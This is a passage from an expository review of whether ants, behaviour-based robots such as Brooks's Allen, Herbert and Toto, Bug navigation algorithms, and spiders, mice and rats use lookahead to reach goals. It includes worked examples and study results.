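Ants can coordinate even when they have no common destination. Arscott, Buehlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic rules for cooperative transport in wood ant nest maintenance*, laid small sticks over the entrances of wood ants' nests. The ants dragged the sticks away, sometimes in pairs, without sharing a direction. A second ant took hold of a moving stick sooner than the first ant had taken hold of a still one. If the stick then moved the way the second ant was pulling, that ant held on for longer. The stick's direction before the second ant joined made no measurable difference to how long that ant held on. Ants that pulled against their partner changed their grip more often.

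A wood ant could follow these rules by feeling how the stick moves, without knowing where the stick should go. The rules produce cooperation but don't specify an end state. Crazy ants also coordinate, but newcomers that know where the nest is keep joining them.

When crazy ants clear the way for a load, the individual ants don't seem to have the goal at all. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, found that some ants remove small obstacles before the load reaches them. The researchers scattered beads around a large piece of food and recorded 292 removals. Ants mostly took beads about 4 centimetres from the food, on the side towards the nest, and dropped them out of the way. A load typically took about three minutes to get through a narrow corridor full of beads, because the ants first had to clear most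 of them, compared with 13 seconds in an empty corridor.

These ants seem to clear beads in response to scent marks, without foreseeing the load's path. The beads don't hinder an ant walking alone, and many of the ants that cleared them had never touched the food. Of the ants that removed a bead, 97% had reached it within two seconds of another ant leaving a scent mark nearby. Such marks were much rarer among ants that left the bead alone. Contact with other ants made no difference to whether an ant removed a bead.

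This trigger is enough to make ants clear more obstacles when they have a large load to carry. Ants that find a large piece of food usually lay scent marks on their way back, whereas most ants that find crumbs don't. Ants typically cleared 58 beads in half an hour when given a large piece, compared with two when given crumbs of the same food. Like other heuristics, the rule can misfire. When the researchers offered tuna oil, which made ants lay many marks but gave them nothing to carry, some ants cleared beads anyway.

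Fonio and colleagues conclude that single ants do not represent the purpose of the clearing, and that it is goal-directed only at the level of the group. This is reasonable if "goal-directed" describes what the group's behaviour achieves. Okasha's stricter sense requires a representation of the goal. To meet that requirement, the researchers cite the scent marks, which they regard as the colony's external representation of possible routes. They did not test whether the colony can compare those routes before it moves the load, as lookahead would require.

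## Robots built from layered behaviours

A team of ants can bring food home although no single ant steers for the whole trip. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to build robots that also had no central controller. Robots are in one way better evidence than ants, because their builders know every rule inside them and nobody has to guess from the behaviour whether a robot planned.

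*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes two earlier mobile robots that planned their movements, Shakey from the late 1960s and the Stanford Cart. Each used its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, worked out a path in the model and then drove along it. They were extremely slow, mostly because perceiving and modelling took so much computing, and they needed surroundings that hardly changed. The Cart lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, so he built robots that checked their sensors continuously instead of building an internal model.

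### The subsumption architecture

Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture. Its parts are small state machines. Each one holds a few numbers and a timer, and changes state when a message arrives or the timer runs out. A group of these machines forms a layer that links sensing to action, for example to avoid obstacles. The builder gets one layer working on the real robot, then adds the next without altering the first.

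In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) explains how a new layer can interfere with an older one. It can inhibit a signal, blocking it, or suppress a signal, replacing it with another. Each message works for only two ticks of the robot's clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of these robots, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer takes over again almost at once.

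Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers and measured distances with sonar. The "avoid" layer treated every echo as a push away from the object that caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. A reflex in this layer also stopped the robot if something was right in front of it as it drove forward. The "wander" layer picked a random heading about every 10 seconds. The third layer, "go-to", looked for a distant place and steered the robot towards it.

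Suppose Allen meets a chair on its way to a place due north. Suppose also, for illustration, that the pull towards that place has strength 1 and each push away from an obstacle has strength 0.25 divided by the square of the obstacle's distance in metres.

1. The go-to layer sends the heading "north". This suppresses the wander layer's heading, so the robot stops wandering.
2. The sonar detects a chair leg 60 centimetres ahead and 20 centimetres to the left. The push from it is about 0.59 backwards and 0.20 to the right.
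3. The robot adds the pull and the push. The sum is 0.41 forwards and 0.20 to the right, so it turns about 26 degrees to the right.
4. If somebody shoves the chair right in front of the robot, the reflex stops it, whatever heading the go-to layer is sending.
5. Once the chair is behind the robot, the push fades. The go-to layer has tracked the robot's real movements from the turning of its wheels (odometry), and it sends a corrected heading.

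No layer contains a description of the chair or a path round it. To arbitrate between layers, the robot replaces the wander heading with the go-to heading, but it blends the go-to heading with the pushes from the avoid layer, much as an ant blends its home vector with remembered views.

### Herbert, the robot that collected drink cans

Jonathan Connell programmed a more ambitious robot, Herbert, to wander through offices, take empty drink cans from people's desks and bring them back to where it had started. Its modules did not send each other messages, and none kept information for longer than three seconds. When several modules sent commands to the same motor, a fixed order of priority determined which command it followed.

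The modules coordinated through the robot's body and surroundings. One module detected can-like shapes with a laser scanner and drove the robot until its arm lined up with a can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began the reach when the wheels stopped, without any signal from the first module. Sensors on the arm then guided the two fingers to either side of the can. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the arm pulled back.

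No module depended on a particular earlier step, so Herbert could make use of chance events. If a person put a can straight into its hand, the hand closed and the arm pulled back as usual.

Herbert found its way back with rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left". It used one set of rules when its hand was empty and another when it held a can, so it didn't need to remember that the outward trip was over.

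Brooks reports that Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times, found them in tens of trials and navigated for many hours. It completed the whole job only once, in a final demonstration, partly because its chips worked loose after 15 minutes or less on average. One complete run is too little evidence to judge how reliably the rules work together.

### Is the purpose only in the observer's eye?

Herbert did not plan paths or build a map, although people watching it could easily think it did both. Brooks concluded that intelligence is in the eye of the observer. He took a similar view of goals and plans, arguing in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next* (1987) that a plan is a useful description for a robot's designer or observer but does nothing for the robot itself.

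Squirt was a 50-gram robot whose whole program took up 1,300 bytes. One of its rules made it drive in spirals until it found a dark spot. Another made it wait there for a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, then drive towards where the noise had come from. After that it looked for darkness again. Over time Squirt moved towards wherever people were active, though neither rule referred to people or activity.

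Whether a robot keeps reaching the same end state after disturbances is a fact about the robot that anyone can test, although Brooks is right that observers can credit such robots with plans they don't have. The goal is also sometimes stored in the robot itself. Allen's go-to layer held a destination and compared it with the robot's position, so the destination was a goal signal like the ant's *g*.

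Brooks didn't run the four tests as such, but we can predict the results of three of them fairly safely from the robots' designs. Allen relied on odometry, so if someone had carried it across the building, it would have headed for the wrong place, as a displaced ant does. Herbert would have applied its door rules in the wrong corridor and gone wherever they led. Both robots would have passed the new-obstacle test, at least with simple obstacles, because Allen avoided people as well as furniture and Herbert could respond to an object coming towards it.

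Herbert would have had mixed results on the changed-goal test. If someone had taken the can out of its hand on the way back, the robot should have switched to its outbound rules at once. But its collecting was pure habit by the standard of the devaluation test. If the cans had become worthless, Herbert would have kept collecting them, because no part of it registered what they were for.

### How the forces cancel in a dead end

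The fourth test, the dead end, exposes a weakness in adding up pulls and pushes. Let *g* be the position of the goal, *x* the position of the robot and *d* the distance between them. Let *o*ᵢ be the nearest point of obstacle *i*, and *r*ᵢ its distance from the robot. The total force is

**F** = *a*(*g* − *x*)/*d* + Σ *b*(*x* − *o*ᵢ)/*r*ᵢ³

The first term is a pull of constant strength *a* towards the goal. The second is the sum of the pushes, each with strength *b*/*r*ᵢ². (The formula has a cube because *x* − *o*ᵢ already has length *r*ᵢ.) The robot moves in the direction of **F** and stops where **F** is zero.

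Suppose the robot drives north into a U-shaped barrier 2 metres wide, with the closed end between it and the goal. It is on the centre line, half a metre from the closed end. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, as before, the forces are:

| Source | Distance | Eastward force | Northward force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | – | 0 | +1 |
| Closed end | 0.5 m | 0 | −1 |
| West wall | 1 m | +0.25 | 0 |
| East wall | 1 m | −0.25 | 0 |
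| Total | | 0 | 0 |

The robot stops, and small disturbances do not free it. At 60 centimetres from the closed end, the wall's push falls to 0.69, so the goal pulls the robot forward again. At 40 centimetres, the push rises to 1.56 and drives it back. If it drifts sideways, the nearer side wall pushes it back to the middle.

The forces can also cancel in front of a chair leg that stands exactly between the robot and the goal. But if the robot drifts even slightly sideways, the leg's repulsion pushes it further to that side. A robot that adds forces can therefore cope well in a furnished room and still get stuck in an alcove.

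Robot builders have three usual ways to free a robot stuck in a pocket. The simplest is to add noise, meaning random movement, until the robot happens to leave. This works in shallow pockets but soon becomes too slow in deeper ones. If the robot moves in random 10-centimetre steps, six in ten towards the closed end and four in ten away from it, each extra 10 centimetres of depth makes the escape take roughly 1.5 times as long. An extra metre makes it take almost 60 times as long. Allen's wander layer already produced noise, but the go-to layer suppressed it when it would have helped.

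Another repair is to have the robot store a mark in memory at each place it has been, and to have each mark push it away. While the robot is stuck, it keeps adding marks at the same spot. If each mark pushes as strongly as a wall, nine of them can drive the robot 1.5 metres back to the mouth of a U 2 metres deep. This frees the robot much faster than adding noise does, but it requires an accurate record of the robot's position, and old marks can later block a good route unless they fade.

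The third repair is wall following. The robot temporarily ignores the pull of the goal and follows the wall out of the U. It needs a rule for when to leave the wall. Some versions have a proof that the robot will reach its goal.

Brooks offered no such proof for his robots. He conceded that nothing guarantees in advance that the interaction of simple behaviours will work, and in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* he listed proving that a behaviour achieves its task as an unsolved problem. He also objected to judging robots by contrived puzzles, arguing that solving unlikely cases makes a robot more complicated and less robust. That objection is fair for many puzzles, but not for a gap between two cupboards, which is common in offices.

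### Kirsh's objection and Brooks's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh thought that these robots faced a more basic limit. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he accepts that simple rules are enough whenever a creature can pick a good next move from what it senses now. Jigsaw puzzles meet this condition. A player can see and feel whether a piece fits, and doesn't need to look ahead because a correct piece never makes a later one impossible to place.

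Many human activities don't meet the condition. Someone making tea for guests has to work out how many cups and how much water to prepare. A driver choosing between two roads home has to think about what each would be like, because the view at the junction doesn't show which to take. Kirsh argues that such tasks require concepts. A creature with a concept can recognise the same thing in different situations and combine that concept with others to think about situations that don't yet exist.

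Kirsh argues that a robot turning back from a dead end sees everything from the other side, so a stored snapshot won't match and the robot needs a record that doesn't depend on its viewpoint. Desert ants do have this difficulty, since views from the outward path don't trigger homing. But they solve this problem without concepts, by learning a separate set of views for the way home.

Kirsh's argument about desires is harder to answer in this way. A robot can choose between hunger and thirst by acting on whichever is stronger, but no fixed order of priority gives sensible results in every case for choosing a meal by taste, cost, comfort and diet together. Herbert's modules had a fixed order, which worked because Herbert had only one job.

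*Intelligence Without Reason*, published the same year, answers critics in general rather than Kirsh in particular. Brooks denies having rejected all representation. He objects to central, symbolic models of the world but allows partial representations that serve a particular task. He also rejects the compromise of putting a conventional planner on top of a reactive robot. He believes his approach could eventually explain human intelligence too, and calls this an empirical question.

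Brooks based his optimism mainly on evolution. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he notes that about three billion years passed between the first single cells and the first insects, whereas writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can move and sense well. The same dates fit Kirsh's view that concepts and language greatly sped up progress. Brooks replied to this reading that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his own. That difference in performance supports starting with sensing and movement, but it doesn't show that more layers of the same kind will be enough for the driver at the junction.

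### Toto, a map made of behaviours

Maja Mataric's *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* describes Toto, her robot in Brooks's laboratory, which could choose between routes. Toto had twelve sonars, a compass and three layers of behaviour. The lowest layer avoided obstacles and followed walls. The middle layer detected landmarks, such as a wall on the left combined with a certain compass heading. The top layer built a map of these landmarks.

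Toto's map was a network of identical small behaviours, all unassigned at first, rather than a picture or table that another program consulted. When Toto detected a new landmark, an unassigned behaviour began to represent it and formed links to the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. After that, it became active whenever Toto seemed to be at its landmark.

A person could send Toto back to a known landmark by pressing buttons. The behaviour for that landmark then sent a signal to its neighbours, which passed it on through the map. This is called spreading activation. The signal added up the length of the links on its way, so each landmark *n* could obtain its shortest distance to the goal, *V*(*n*), from its neighbours *m*:

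*V*(*n*) = the smallest value of *L*(*n*, *m*) + *V*(*m*)

Here *L*(*n*, *m*) is the length of the link between the two landmarks, and *V* is zero at the goal. Suppose Toto is at landmark A and has to get to E. One route runs through B and C, with links of 3, 2 and 2 metres, and the other through D, with links of 4 and 5 metres. The signal reaches A with totals of 7 metres from B's side and 9 from D's side, so Toto sets off for B. At B, the signal directs it to C.

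If Toto then finds the way from B to C blocked, it has to go back to A and through D. *Integration of representation into goal-driven behavior-based robots* (Mataric, 1992) reports that Toto could update its map and find another route when it couldn't reach its goal. In the example, losing the link raises B's distance to the goal from 4 to 12 metres and A's to 9. Toto turns round because A is now nearer to the goal than B is, even though going there undoes its progress. A robot that only added up forces would have stayed at the blockage.

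Toto completed more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, according to *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, a book chapter on the same work. The table compares Toto's design with those of the two earlier robots.

| Test | Allen and Herbert | Toto |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Would probably go to the wrong place | Could find its place on the map again after getting lost |
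| New obstacle | Pass at simple obstacles | Pass at simple obstacles |
| Dead end | Adding forces can leave a robot stuck in a U | Could turn back and take another known route |
| Changed goal or route | Herbert would keep collecting worthless cans | Took a new route as soon as its goal changed, but only to places it had visited |

### Lookahead without a centre

In the example, the behaviour for landmark A receives the totals 7 and 9 before Toto moves. Each total is the length of a possible route, and the smaller one determines the first step. Toto therefore compares routes before it acts, which counts as lookahead.

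Toto compares routes, but the comparison is spread over many small parts and, as Brooks stressed, no part ever holds a complete route. At each landmark, the robot gets only the direction to travel next. A ball rolling into a bowl follows a slope that exists without it, whereas Toto has to compute its slope by sending signals along links that represent journeys between places. A new goal or a missing link changes the slope everywhere on the map, including at places where Toto has had no experience of the change. Herbert's door rules could not adapt like that.

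Toto is therefore a partial answer to Kirsh's objection. It can deal with some dead ends and distant goals without a central planner or symbols it can recombine. But it does so by storing a model of how places connect, which supports Kirsh's point that what a robot senses now is sometimes not enough. It also can't take advice, because it can't even represent a place it hasn't visited.

Lynn Andrea Stein removed that last restriction in *Imagination and Situated Cognition* (1991) with a version called MetaToto. She gave the robot a photographed floor plan and a program that calculated what its sonars and compass would read at each point on the plan. The existing layers then explored the plan as if the robot were driving through the building, and built the usual map of landmarks. Afterwards the robot could drive to real places it had explored only on the plan. MetaToto could not tell imagined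 landmarks from real ones, but if the plan was incomplete or wrong, the robot added what it found to the same map.

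## What simple navigation rules can guarantee

Toto could back out of a blocked corridor because it had a map. Brooks's earlier robots had no map and no guarantee of getting out of a dead end. Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, studied how little a robot needs to know and remember for such a guarantee. They described two methods, Bug1 and Bug2, and proved that each either gets the robot to the target or correctly reports that the target can't be reached.

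The robot in the proof is a point on a flat plane. It knows its own coordinates and the target's, and it notices an obstacle only by touching it. It can move straight towards the target, follow the edge of an obstacle, or stop. It can remember only a few numbers, far too few to store a map.

### Why the obvious rule fails

The obvious rule is to head for the target and follow the edge of any obstacle until that direction is clear. This would take an ant round a simple barrier, but Lumelsky and Stepanov (1986), in *Dynamic Path Planning for a Mobile Automaton with Limited Information*, showed that it can send a robot round the same loop for ever. With other arrangements of obstacles, it takes the robot farther and farther from the target.

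In a U-shaped barrier, the rule keeps turning the robot back into the same corner, as it would an ant. The robot could escape if it remembered how far it was from the target when it hit the wall, and followed the wall until it was closer than that. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) tested such memory in 200 simulated indoor layouts, each 14 metres square. The rule without memory reached the target within five minutes in about 60% of the layouts, compared with about 90% for four versions with some memory. One of the four stored only the distance at the last hit, and its success rate fell to about 60% when its distance sensor had typical errors of 6 metres.

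### Bug1 and Bug2

Bug1 explores the whole edge of every obstacle it hits:

1. Go straight towards the target. On hitting an obstacle, store the hit point.
2. Follow the edge all the way round to the hit point, and store the place on it that is closest to the target.
3. Return to that closest place by the shorter way along the edge. If the straight line to the target leads into the obstacle, report that the target is unreachable. Otherwise go back to step 1.

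Bug2 keeps to the straight line from start to target as far as it can:

1. Follow the line. On hitting an obstacle, store the hit point.
2. Follow the edge, always turning the same way at first contact, until it meets the line again at a place closer to the target than the hit point, with the way ahead clear. Then go back to step 1.
3. If the edge leads back to the hit point before the robot finds such a place, report that the target is unreachable.

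Suppose a U-shaped barrier is 2 metres wide and 2 metres deep, with thin walls. A robot heading north to its target hits the middle of the closed end from the inside. Bug2 walks 1 metre west, 2 metres south, round the tip of the wall, 2 metres north and 1 metre east. After these 6 metres it is back on its line to the target, on the far side of the closed end. Bug1 walks the full 12 metres round the walls and then another 6 to reach the same place.

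Bug1 always finishes. It leaves each obstacle at the point closest to the target and only gets closer until it hits another one, so it never meets the same obstacle twice. It can meet only a finite number of obstacles, because each lies at least partly within the circle around the target that passes through the start, and Lumelsky and Stepanov assume that any such circle contains finitely many. Bug1 is also right whenever it reports that it can't reach the target. It does so when the straight line from the closest point to the target leads into the obstacle. That line can't leave the obstacle before reaching the target, since the exit would be even closer to the target than the closest point, so either the robot or the target must be walled in.

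Bug2's hit points all lie on the start-target line, each closer to the target than the last. The line crosses the obstacles' edges a limited number of times, so the robot can hit obstacles only a limited number of times. If the target is reachable, the robot can always leave an obstacle, because the line enters the obstacle at the hit point and must come out nearer the target. A robot that follows the whole edge will pass that exit.

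### How long the paths can get

Let *D* be the straight distance from start to target, *p* the perimeter of an obstacle, and *n* the number of times the start-target line crosses that obstacle's edge. The longest possible paths are

Bug1: *D* + 1.5 Σ*p*

Bug2: *D* + Σ*np*/2

Bug1's sum covers obstacles at least partly within distance *D* of the target. Bug2's covers only those on the line.

Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no method that lacks complete information about the obstacles can guarantee a path much shorter than *D* + Σ*p*. Suppose a robot is 100 metres from its target, at the closed end of a narrow corridor that opens away from the target. The best it can do is follow one wall for 40 metres to the mouth and then travel 140 metres back outside the corridor, 180 metres in all. If every piece of wall the robot never touched were removed, its path would be the same, but the only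 obstacle left would be one thin wall with a perimeter of 80 metres, counting both sides. The robot would then have travelled the distance to the target plus the perimeter, 100 + 80 metres. Someone can build a scene like this for any method a robot uses.

For a distance of 100 metres and one obstacle with a perimeter of 80 metres, the bounds are:

| Method | Formula | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, in its worst scene | about *D* + *p* | at least about 180 m |
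| Bug1 | *D* + 1.5*p* | at most 220 m |
| Bug2, 2 crossings | *D* + *p* | at most 180 m |
| Bug2, 4 crossings | *D* + 2*p* | at most 260 m |
| Bug2, 10 crossings | *D* + 5*p* | at most 500 m |

A box-shaped obstacle gives two crossings, and Bug2 should average about 140 metres, because it always turns the same way, which is sometimes the short way round and sometimes the long way. More crossings require an obstacle with pockets. Even then, Bug2 repeats a stretch of wall only if the start or the target lies inside the outline of a rubber band stretched round the obstacle. In one such maze with ten crossings, the robot passed the worst stretch three times, while the bound is five.

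These bounds depend on perimeters, so the path can be far longer than the best one. If a robot running Bug1 hits a 200-metre wall 3 metres from its end, it still goes all the way round. *Multidimensional online robot motion* describes CBUG, a remedy by Gabriely and Rimon. The robot runs Bug1 inside an imaginary ellipse around the start and target, treats the ellipse as a wall, and tries a larger ellipse if it can't reach the target. Ant teams in a cul-de-sac also make short attempts before long ones, though nobody has proved a bound for them.

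### What takes the place of lookahead

Lumelsky and Stepanov call their methods "nonheuristic" because they come with a proof. Engineers often use "heuristic" for a method that usually works but has no guarantee. Heading for the target and following a wall are still simple rules without lookahead. The rule for switching between them, which depends on a few stored numbers, makes the combination reliable.

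The one small exception is in Bug1's third step, where the robot compares two ways back along the edge and takes the shorter, a minimal form of lookahead. The guarantee of arrival doesn't depend on this comparison, but LaValle (2020) notes that without it the robot might follow each edge up to twice instead of one and a half times.

The results on the four tests follow from the design and the proof:

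| Test | Bug1 and Bug2 |
|---|---|
| Displacement | Pass from any starting point, if the robot knows its new position |
| New obstacle | Guaranteed pass at the first meeting |
| Dead end | Guaranteed pass, but without choosing the shorter exit in advance |
| Changed goal or route | Can start towards new coordinates at once, but can't tell that a target has become worthless |

Escaping from dead ends, even every time, is therefore poor evidence that a robot is planning. Planning could still shorten its path if the robot knew enough about the obstacles to compare routes.

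### What the proof requires

The guarantee for edge-following robots holds only in a flat world. On a plane, a robot that meets an obstacle can only go left or right, and following the edge brings it back to where it began. In three dimensions, there are infinitely many ways around an obstacle. *Multidimensional online robot motion* proves that a robot exploring by touch in three or more dimensions can always be forced to travel arbitrarily many times the length of the shortest path. The paper's methods for such spaces need passages slightly wider than the robot and a memory that grows with the size of the space.

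The robot also needs accurate measurements. Bug2 needs the robot's exact position to recognise the start-target line. Bug1 needs only the direction and distance of the target, but errors in those could make the robot leave the wall at the wrong place. When McGuire and colleagues made the simulated robots track their own position with noisy speed readings, the methods with memory succeeded much less often. At all but the lowest noise level, the obvious rule did best. It stores no positions, so the noise affects only its estimate of the target's direction.

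A robot without coordinates can still be guaranteed to find a goal in a finite connected maze if it can leave marks. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026) describes Trémaux's nineteenth-century rule for doing this. The walker marks a passage each time it goes through, prefers unmarked passages and never enters one with two marks. It doesn't need to know where the goal is, but the number of marks grows with the size of the maze.

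The target and obstacles must not move, since a door that closes behind the robot can make its stored hit point useless. The robot must also be able to undo its moves. If it drops off a ledge while exploring an edge and can't climb back up, it can't return to the closest point.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee doesn't extend to tasks with prerequisites. Suppose the target is in a locked room and the key hangs at the other end of the building. A robot running Bug1 goes round the room, finds no way in and reports that the target is unreachable. This is correct for a robot that can only move. A robot that could carry a key might get in, but it would first have to move away from the target to fetch it. Bug1 has no rule for doing this, since picking up the key wouldn't bring the robot closer to the target and following walls need not lead it to the key.

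A person could give the robot the key's position as its target, then the room's position once it had the key. Bug1 would reach both, but the person would have worked out the order. The robot might also find the key by luck or learn the sequence from past rewards. Lookahead becomes useful when the sequence is new and mistakes have serious consequences.

### When remembering and planning pay off

In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) tested how much lookahead helps when obstacles keep changing. Every day, a simulated agent had to get from the centre of a 15-by-15 grid to food in a corner, 14 steps away. It could see only the four neighbouring cells. Barriers filled 30% of the grid, and about 10% of them moved each day. The agent tracked its position by path integration, but 2% of its moves went wrong.

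Most agents combined two strategies, switching when one failed or ran out of time. The "greedy" strategy used a sense like smell to step closer to the food. The "least-visited" strategy moved to the neighbouring cell the agent had entered least often that day. The "path" strategy repeated the previous day's moves. The planning agent remembered what it had seen for up to five days and learned how much to trust memories of each age. It used these memories to build a likely map, compared paths on it and planned again when it met an unexpected barrier.

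| Strategy | Average steps | Median steps | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 1,965 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Random steps, without turning straight back | 536 | 329 | 5,700 |
| Greedy, then random without turning back | 200 | 37 | 3,300 |
| Least-visited | 250 | 198 | 1,500 |
| Greedy, then least-visited | 99 | 33 | 1,800 |
| Path, then least-visited | 209 | 155 | 1,700 |
| Planning, then least-visited | 80 | 35 | 1,700 |
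| Planning with complete knowledge | 15.5 | 14 | 51 |

Among the strategies without complete knowledge, planning had the best average, but the greedy agent came close once it could remember which cells it had visited that day. On a typical day the two were about equally fast. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planner because it couldn't smell the food and had to find it on the first day. Without the early days, the planner's average fell to about 50 steps.

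The planner's advantage grew with distance and with the number of barriers. On larger grids, when no moves went wrong, the greedy agent that fell back on random steps needed over 30 times as many steps as the planner. Movement errors reduced the planner's advantage because they made it store barriers in the wrong places, and with enough errors the greedy agent did better. Madani and colleagues didn't count computation, which would also have favoured the simpler agents. They didn't test a Bug algorithm either, so the results don't show how much a stored hit point would have reduced the planner's lead.

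Repeating yesterday's path worked well only when no barriers moved and no moves went wrong. Under those conditions, the path agent averaged 39 steps, compared with 70 for the greedy agent with the least-visited rule and 18 for the planning agent.

The time limit on each strategy also mattered. The agents normally doubled a strategy's limit whenever they returned to that strategy on the same day. With the limit fixed at five steps, the greedy agent with random steps kept going back into the same dead ends and couldn't complete the trials.

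In a last set of tests, the food changed location, and every move the agents made worked as intended. When the food alternated between two corners, a planner with one day's memory averaged 178 steps, and one with two days' memory averaged 28. When the food appeared at random in any of four corners, a planner with five days' memory still averaged 159 steps, about the same as the greedy agent with random steps.

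## Spiders, mice and rats that may plan a detour

Madani and colleagues' simulated agents saved many steps on large grids by planning, so animals that hunt or flee among obstacles might also benefit from it. Some of the best evidence that animals look ahead comes from mice, rats and jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, though a simpler explanation is also possible in each case.

### *Portia* spiders and the two walkways

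*Portia* eats other spiders. *Extended spider cognition* describes how it hunts an orb weaver sitting in its web. It watches the prey from a distance, then takes a roundabout path to a spot near the top of the web, often losing sight of the prey on the way. From there it lowers itself on a thread until it can grab the orb weaver.

Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson studied such detours in the laboratory in the 1990s. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an experiment with prey in one of two trays. A spider could reach each tray only by climbing a bent metal rod. The spider looked around from a pedestal, climbed down and walked to the rod that led to the prey, even if it first had to walk away from the prey.

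*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter version. From the top of a tower, a spider could see two boxes, one with lures made from prey spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box from the platform below. Water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the platform. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down, walk directly away from them to the start of the correct walkway, and follow it. The experimenters removed the lures and leaves once the spider had left the tower, so it could no longer use the sight of them to guide its route.

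Each spider had one trial and no experience of the apparatus. Of 266 spiders, 251 (94%) took the correct walkway. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that all 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider tested in this kind of arrangement chose correctly more often than expected by chance.

The spiders did much better than the ants on the dead-end test because they moved away from the goal promptly and on their first attempt. They also didn't try to leap straight at the lures.

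The spider could still have chosen its walkway with a few rules for moving its eyes:

1. Look at the prey.
2. Move the gaze along any solid edge that leads away from it.
3. If the edge breaks off, return to the prey and try another edge.
4. When an edge reaches the platform, remember that spot and walk to it.

A spider with these rules would find the correct walkway without considering the other one. Some evidence fits this explanation. In 1999, Tarsitano and Richard Andrew reported that spiders looked more along a complete route than along one with a gap. According to a later description of *Portia*'s detours, quoted in *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, the spider plans only the initial stage by scanning the route.

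This scanning comes close to lookahead, because the spider's gaze travels along a possible route before its body does. But lookahead involves comparing routes, and a spider following these rules would take the first one it found that leads to the prey. The walkway experiment shows that *Portia* can tell a route that leads to prey from one that doesn't. Researchers could test whether it also compares routes by offering it two walkways of different lengths that both lead to prey.

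Either way, the spider has to remember where to go after the prey is out of sight, so it needs a goal signal. Cross and colleagues go further and argue that *Portia* is what Dennett called a Popperian creature, an animal that solves problems by forming a plan before it acts. They stress that it does this without training and with a brain that would fit on a pinhead.

### Mice that run to the edge of a missing wall

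A mouse that hears a sudden loud noise runs for shelter. *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice* shows that this response depends on where the mouse is as well as on the noise. Mice outside the shelter fled every time, but mice already inside fled only 6% of the time, although the noise was almost as loud there.

Fleeing mice can also avoid a dead end they know. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice explored an arena for about ten minutes. The central path, which led directly towards the shelter, was a dead end, but the paths on either side were open. When a threat appeared, the mice took a side path in 82% of escapes, heading for it from the start. When the central path was open, they took it 60% of the time.

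These choices look planned, but mice can also store parts of a route and keep using them after those parts stop making sense. Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, let mice explore a round platform for 20 minutes. A wall 50 centimetres wide stood between the shelter and the area where the mice would later hear a threatening noise. The experimenters then removed the wall and began playing the noise. In 42% of escapes on the left side, the mice first ran towards the place where the wall's edge had been. The team had found the same behaviour in 2021 and concluded that mice remember the edge as a subgoal, a place to run to on the way to the shelter.

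The new experiment tested how they learn it. While exploring, mice sometimes ran from the threat area straight to the wall's edge. The researchers made cells in a movement-planning area of the brain sensitive to light, so that two seconds of light through an optic fibre made the mouse stop and turn left. A computer switched on the light whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line on its way to the left edge. These mice still explored the wall, its edge and the rest of the platform as much as the others did.

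The team varied which runs it interrupted, with eight mice in each group:

| Runs that the mice could make while the wall was there | Later escapes towards the missing edge |
|---|---|
| All runs | 42% of 26 |
| No direct runs from the threat area to the edge | 13% of 23 |
| Two direct runs to the edge, then no more | 65% of 23 |
| Runs to the edge, but not straight on to the shelter | 55% of 23 |
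| Runs to the edge from beside the threat zone, but not from inside it | 63% of 19 |

To learn the subgoal, the mice had to run at the edge, and one or two runs were enough. They did not learn it just by seeing the wall and walking around it. Results from the third group rule out the possibility that the light taught mice to avoid the edge. Results from the fourth show that the mice didn't need to reach the shelter quickly after the run.

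Shamash and colleagues simulated an animal that plans its route from an up-to-date map. Once the wall was gone, it ran straight to the shelter 94% of the time. Many of the real mice instead ran to where the wall's edge had been, like the ants that kept walking round a covered pit. A simulated planner that corrected its map slowly also ran to the missing edge, so the mice may have been planning with an outdated map.

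The mice were also doing more than repeating a movement, because when they started close to where the wall had been, they ran directly to the shelter. Across 207 escapes, a mouse's position on the platform predicted whether it would run to the wall's edge, while its distance from the start of its earlier runs did not. The simulation that best matched the mice divided the platform into regions and stored a value for moving from one region to another, such as from the threat area to the wall's edge. This is a heuristic that uses a map, because the mouse locates itself on the map and uses the stored value to choose where to run.

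### Tolman and Honzik's blocked path

The classic evidence of planning in rats comes from a maze that Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik built in 1930. *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* (Singer, Abroms and Zentall, 2006) describes the maze. Three paths led from a junction to the same food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest, and paths 1 and 2 shared the last stretch.

When the experimenters blocked path 1 before it joined path 2, the rats took path 2. When they blocked the stretch that the two paths shared, the rats went back to the junction and tended to take path 3. The rats had reached the block by path 1, so nothing bad had happened to them on path 2. They seemed to skip path 2 by combining the fact that it led into the shared stretch with the fact that this stretch was now closed.

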